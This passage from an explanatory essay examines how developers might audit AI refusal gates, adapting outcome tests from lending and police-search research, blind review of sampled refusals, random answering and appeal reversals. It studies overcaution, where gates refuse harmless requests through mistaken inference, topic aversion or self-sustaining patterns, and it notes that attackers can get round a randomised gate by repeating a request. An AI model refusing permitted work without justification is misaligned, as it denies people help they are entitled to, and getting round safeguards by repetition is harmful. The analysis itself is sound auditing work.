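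Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real hospital records, using two categories with no obvious order (the patient's insurer and the source of admission). Swapping these for values typical of another racial group changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average. But changing the insurer from a private company to Medicaid, a public programme for people with low incomes, moved its choices by 40 points. The weight they had given to Medicaid in that test justified a change of only about 10 points.

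The models may also have been poor at learning from examples in general. With 12 fields per patient, Sonnet put the wrong patient first about 28 percentage points more often than the regression did. The regression also had an advantage because it assumed a linear relationship, which was correct. The low slopes therefore don't show that models have a special difficulty with group-linked information.

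The experiment is about ranking, but an auditor could adapt it to study refusal. The auditor would write requests to a fictional service, decide which ones led to harm, and control how strongly a certain phrase predicted harm. The model would see past requests with their outcomes and a stated cost ratio. The auditor would then add the phrase to new requests and measure how much more often the model refused them.

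How much a model should rely on the phrase would depend on the other evidence in each request. Suppose helping with a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and the phrase multiplies the odds of harm by 8. Adding the phrase should then change the decision only for requests whose odds of harm were between 1 to 800 and 1 to 100 without it. If 30 per cent of the requests are in that range, the refusal rate should rise by 30 percentage points. If the phrase doesn't predict harm, the refusal rate shouldn't change. A model whose refusal rate rose by 30 points in both cases would be making the same mistake as DeepSeek.

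Such an audit would test whether a model can weigh evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the model's everyday refusals are justified. A well-defended model should arguably distrust examples in a prompt, because an attacker could invent them. To audit a gate in real use, the developer would have to estimate how well the phrase predicts harm in actual conversations, which requires knowing which conversations led to harm.

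### Outcome tests and why averages mislead

Gary Becker proposed testing for bias by comparing outcomes across groups. If a bank holds Black borrowers to a higher standard, those who get loans should repay more often than white borrowers. If police searches find contraband less often in one group, that suggests officers search its members on weaker evidence. Applied to refusals, the test would compare how often refused requests from different groups prove harmful.

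But a group's average can mislead. Suppose a gate refuses every request with at least a 1 per cent risk of harm. It refuses 200 requests from one group, of which 100 carry a 2 per cent risk and 100 a 20 per cent risk, so on average 11 per cent are harmful. It refuses 120 requests from another group, of which 100 carry a 2 per cent risk and 20 a 20 per cent risk, so on average 5 per cent are harmful. The outcome test suggests that the gate is stricter with the second group, although it applies the same threshold to both.

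This is the problem of infra-marginality. The test should compare the requests that the gate only just refuses, but the average also includes requests far above the threshold. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show that adding search rates doesn't necessarily solve it. In their example, police search 71 per cent of one group and find contraband in 39 per cent of those searches, compared with 64 and 44 per cent for another group. The first group's higher search rate and lower success rate both suggest bias against it, but the same four figures can arise when officers search members of the first group above a 30 per cent risk of carrying contraband and members of the second above 25 per cent, which is bias against the second.

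Simoiu and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that estimates the thresholds themselves. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Searched (per cent of stops) | Contraband found (per cent of searches) | Estimated search threshold (per cent risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1 | 32 | 15 |
| Black | 5.4 | 29 | 7 |
| Hispanic | 4.1 | 19 | 6 |
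| Asian | 1.7 | 26 | 13 |

Police in Raleigh found contraband in 16 per cent of their searches of Black drivers and 13 per cent of their searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The estimated thresholds were 6 per cent for Black drivers and 9 per cent for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think officers could more easily tell which Black drivers had contraband, perhaps because it was more often in plain view.

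These estimates depend on assumptions about how risk varies within each group and between departments. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, criticise the method for being sensitive to these assumptions and propose a simpler test. Applied to refusals, their test would find that a gate is stricter with one group than another only if it refused that group's requests more often and a smaller share of that group's refused requests were harmful.

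Suppose the two groups in the refusal example each send 1,000 requests, and the gate refuses 20 per cent of the first group's requests and 12 per cent of the second's. The second group sends proportionally fewer harmful requests but is also refused less often, so the combined test correctly shows no evidence of bias.

Gaebler and Goel prove that the conclusion is right when both comparisons point the same way and one condition holds. As estimated risk rises, the share of people at that risk who belong to a given group must either keep rising or keep falling. They found that this condition roughly held in data on lending, law school, bail and police stops. When they applied the test to 2.8 million stops in California, it indicated widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

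The condition can fail when one group's intentions are harder to read, as may happen with people who write in a second language. Suppose two groups each send 1,000 requests, 25 of them harmful, and the gate refuses any request whose risk of harm reaches 5 per cent.

| Group | Refused requests | Risk of each refused request (per cent) | Other requests | Risk of each other request (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
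| Clear messages | 100 | 25 | 900 | 0 |
| Unclear messages | 300 | 6 | 700 | 1 |

The gate refuses requests from the group with unclear messages three times as often, and a much smaller share of those refused requests are harmful. Anyone relying on the combined test would wrongly conclude that the gate used a lower threshold for that group. The result would still be useful because it would show the developer whose messages the gate classifies poorly.

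Even a correct finding that thresholds differ between groups wouldn't establish dislike. Bohren and colleagues point out that outcome tests usually assume the decision-maker's beliefs are accurate. A gate that overestimated one group's risk would refuse that group's members at a lower true risk than members of other groups, without any dislike of them.

A more basic problem with refusals is that one-sided feedback leaves a developer with no outcomes for refused requests and few for answered ones, whereas police learn what is in a car by searching it. To run an outcome test on refusals, the developer would need either a substitute for the outcome or a way to observe some of the outcomes that refusals normally prevent.

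### Blind review of sampled refusals

Reviewers' judgements are the most practical substitute. The developer would draw a random sample of refusals, mix in some answered requests, and hide the gate's decisions from the reviewers. For each conversation, reviewers would estimate the risk and say whether they would have answered. Removing hints about a user's race or religion would help limit reviewers' biases, but hints that change the meaning of a request would have to stay.

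The sample has to be large when harm is rare. If answering a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing a category is worthwhile when more than about 1 per cent of its requests are harmful. Suppose the true share is 1.5 per cent. A sample of 200 would contain three harmful requests on average, but about a fifth of such samples would contain one or none, and the developer might then wrongly relax the refusal rule.

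Reviewers also have no more information than the gate about what someone like the malware analyst would do with an answer. The developer could test how well they judge such cases by adding requests whose purpose it already knows, such as those from an authorized security exercise.

Internal review may miss mistakes that everyone involved shares. If the written policy wrongly treats all questions about a subject as dangerous, reviewers who follow it will approve the refusals. Some reviewers should therefore judge the likely harm without seeing the policy, and some should come from outside the company.

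Review also has to lead to changes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals that compared decisions the board had randomly selected for quality review with later rulings on the same cases. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

### Answering some requests at random

Developers can observe what happens after a model answers the requests a gate refuses only if they let it answer some of them. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues explain why a fixed cutoff can prevent learning in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019). They simulated a new bank that had applicants' credit scores but didn't know how likely people with each score were to repay. If the bank began by lending only to people with scores above 650, the model it trained on the results was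 essentially useless, however much data it collected.

A lower cutoff would help, but the bank would still learn nothing about the people below it. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a decision-maker can learn the best rule if everyone has some chance of acceptance, even a small one. The decision-maker could even accept every hundredth person instead of choosing at random.

Suppose a gate would refuse 50,000 questions about lock-picking each month. The developer answers a random 2 per cent of them, or 1,000, and later finds that three led to harm, so the estimated share of harmful requests in the whole category is 0.3 per cent. If answering a harmful request is 10 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing is worthwhile only when that share is above about 9 per cent. Even if the developer noticed just a tenth of the harm, the estimate would be 3 per cent, so the developer should probably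 answer these questions.

Attackers can get past a random gate by repeating a request. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of being answered, someone who sends the request 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The developer could reduce this risk by making one random choice for each account and keeping to it, though an attacker could still open more accounts.

The lottery leaves no asker worse off, because the gate would have refused all of them under the existing rule, though some people will still object that chance shouldn't decide who gets help. The people it could hurt are the victims of misuse, who haven't agreed to take part. This is a strong reason to limit random answers to categories where the worst likely outcome is minor.

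Kilbertus and colleagues also reject complete randomisation when the stakes are high, because it would mean releasing criminal defendants on a coin flip. A developer can therefore test whether its gate is justified by answering requests at random for lock-picking, but not for pathogens.

### What reversed decisions can prove

Appeals also provide evidence, because the number that succeed can set a minimum for the number of mistakes a company made, as Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, show. If a platform removes a million posts and later admits that 47,000 removals were mistakes, it made at least 47,000 mistakes, regardless of who appealed. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of how often a company is wrong, because people who appeal aren't a random sample.

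The general result is

wrongful decisions ≥ (1 − ε) × reversed decisions

where ε is the share of reversals that weren't real admissions of error, such as goodwill gestures. Suppose the platform had promised that no more than 3 per cent of its removals would be wrong. The reversals amount to 4.7 per cent, so it has broken its promise unless more than 36 per cent of them weren't real admissions.

The result assumes that each reversal concerns a different decision from the group being assessed, and that the second reviewer has the same evidence and applies the same policy as strictly as the first. To use the result to test a target, the company must also have set that target in advance. Agarwal and colleagues suggest estimating ε by having someone re-examine a sample of successful appeals without knowing their outcomes. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they haven't tried the method on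 real data.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The reversals equalled 0.37 per cent of bans and 10.6 per cent of appeals. If all 42,000 reversals corrected mistaken bans from that period, at least 0.37 per cent of the period's bans were wrong. But the figures are grouped by calendar period, so some reversals may concern earlier bans, such as the 1.45 million from the second half of 2025.

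Some account bans may have nothing to do with harmful requests, because Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported regions. Users usually can't formally appeal a single refusal. A developer could add a button that asks for a second review, but if a malware analyst then sent a letter from an employer, the reviewer would have new evidence, so a reversal wouldn't count towards the minimum. Second reviews would mostly detect refusals that were wrong based on the original text alone, such as a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon.

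A low number of reversals doesn't show that a gate is working well. A company can reduce the number by rejecting more appeals, and if the reviewers share the gate's mistakes, they will uphold its bad decisions. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the method can't detect discrimination. One group might have more reversals because its members appeal more often.

### What each explanation predicts

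None of these tests can identify the cause alone, but a developer can learn more by changing the gate's information and observing how its decisions change. The developer could give the gate more information about each request, such as the whole conversation. They could also correct the base rates the gate relies on, either by retraining it or by giving the correct rates to the people who set its threshold. Or they could collect a fresh sample of outcomes from requests that the gate would normally refuse.

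A gate can fail to respond to correct base rates without being averse to the topic. The models that Wu and Xiao tested barely adjusted to evidence about patients, where aversion is an unlikely explanation. The developer should therefore run the same test on an unrelated topic. If the gate adjusts there but keeps refusing questions about malware, aversion becomes more plausible. If it doesn't adjust on either topic, it may be bad at using base rates.

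Self-sustaining refusals are the easiest to mistake for justified ones. If refusals have driven away most of the harmless users, a sample of the people who still ask will make the topic look risky. To find out whether the refusals are justified, the developer would have to refuse less for long enough that the harmless users heard about it and came back, which is safe only for low-stakes topics.

The table shows what to expect if a gate can use the information and is stricter with a topic for only one reason. A real gate may be stricter for several reasons at once, and its response will then be a mixture.

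| Reason for the stricter treatment | Better information about each request | Correct base rates | Fresh sample of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate inference | The gate relies less on the proxy, and false refusals fall | No change | Harm is as common as the gate assumed, so the refusals continue |
| Mistaken inference | The gate relies less on the proxy, and the mistake matters less | Refusals rise or fall to the justified level | Harm is more or less common than the gate assumed, and refusals change once it learns this |
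| Aversion to a topic | The gate still refuses requests that the information shows to be harmless | No change | Harm is too rare to justify the refusals, but they continue |
| Self-sustaining pattern | False refusals fall, and may keep falling as more people supply context | No change if the rates describe only the people who still ask | Current users confirm the risk, but the risk falls if harmless users return after the gate relaxes |
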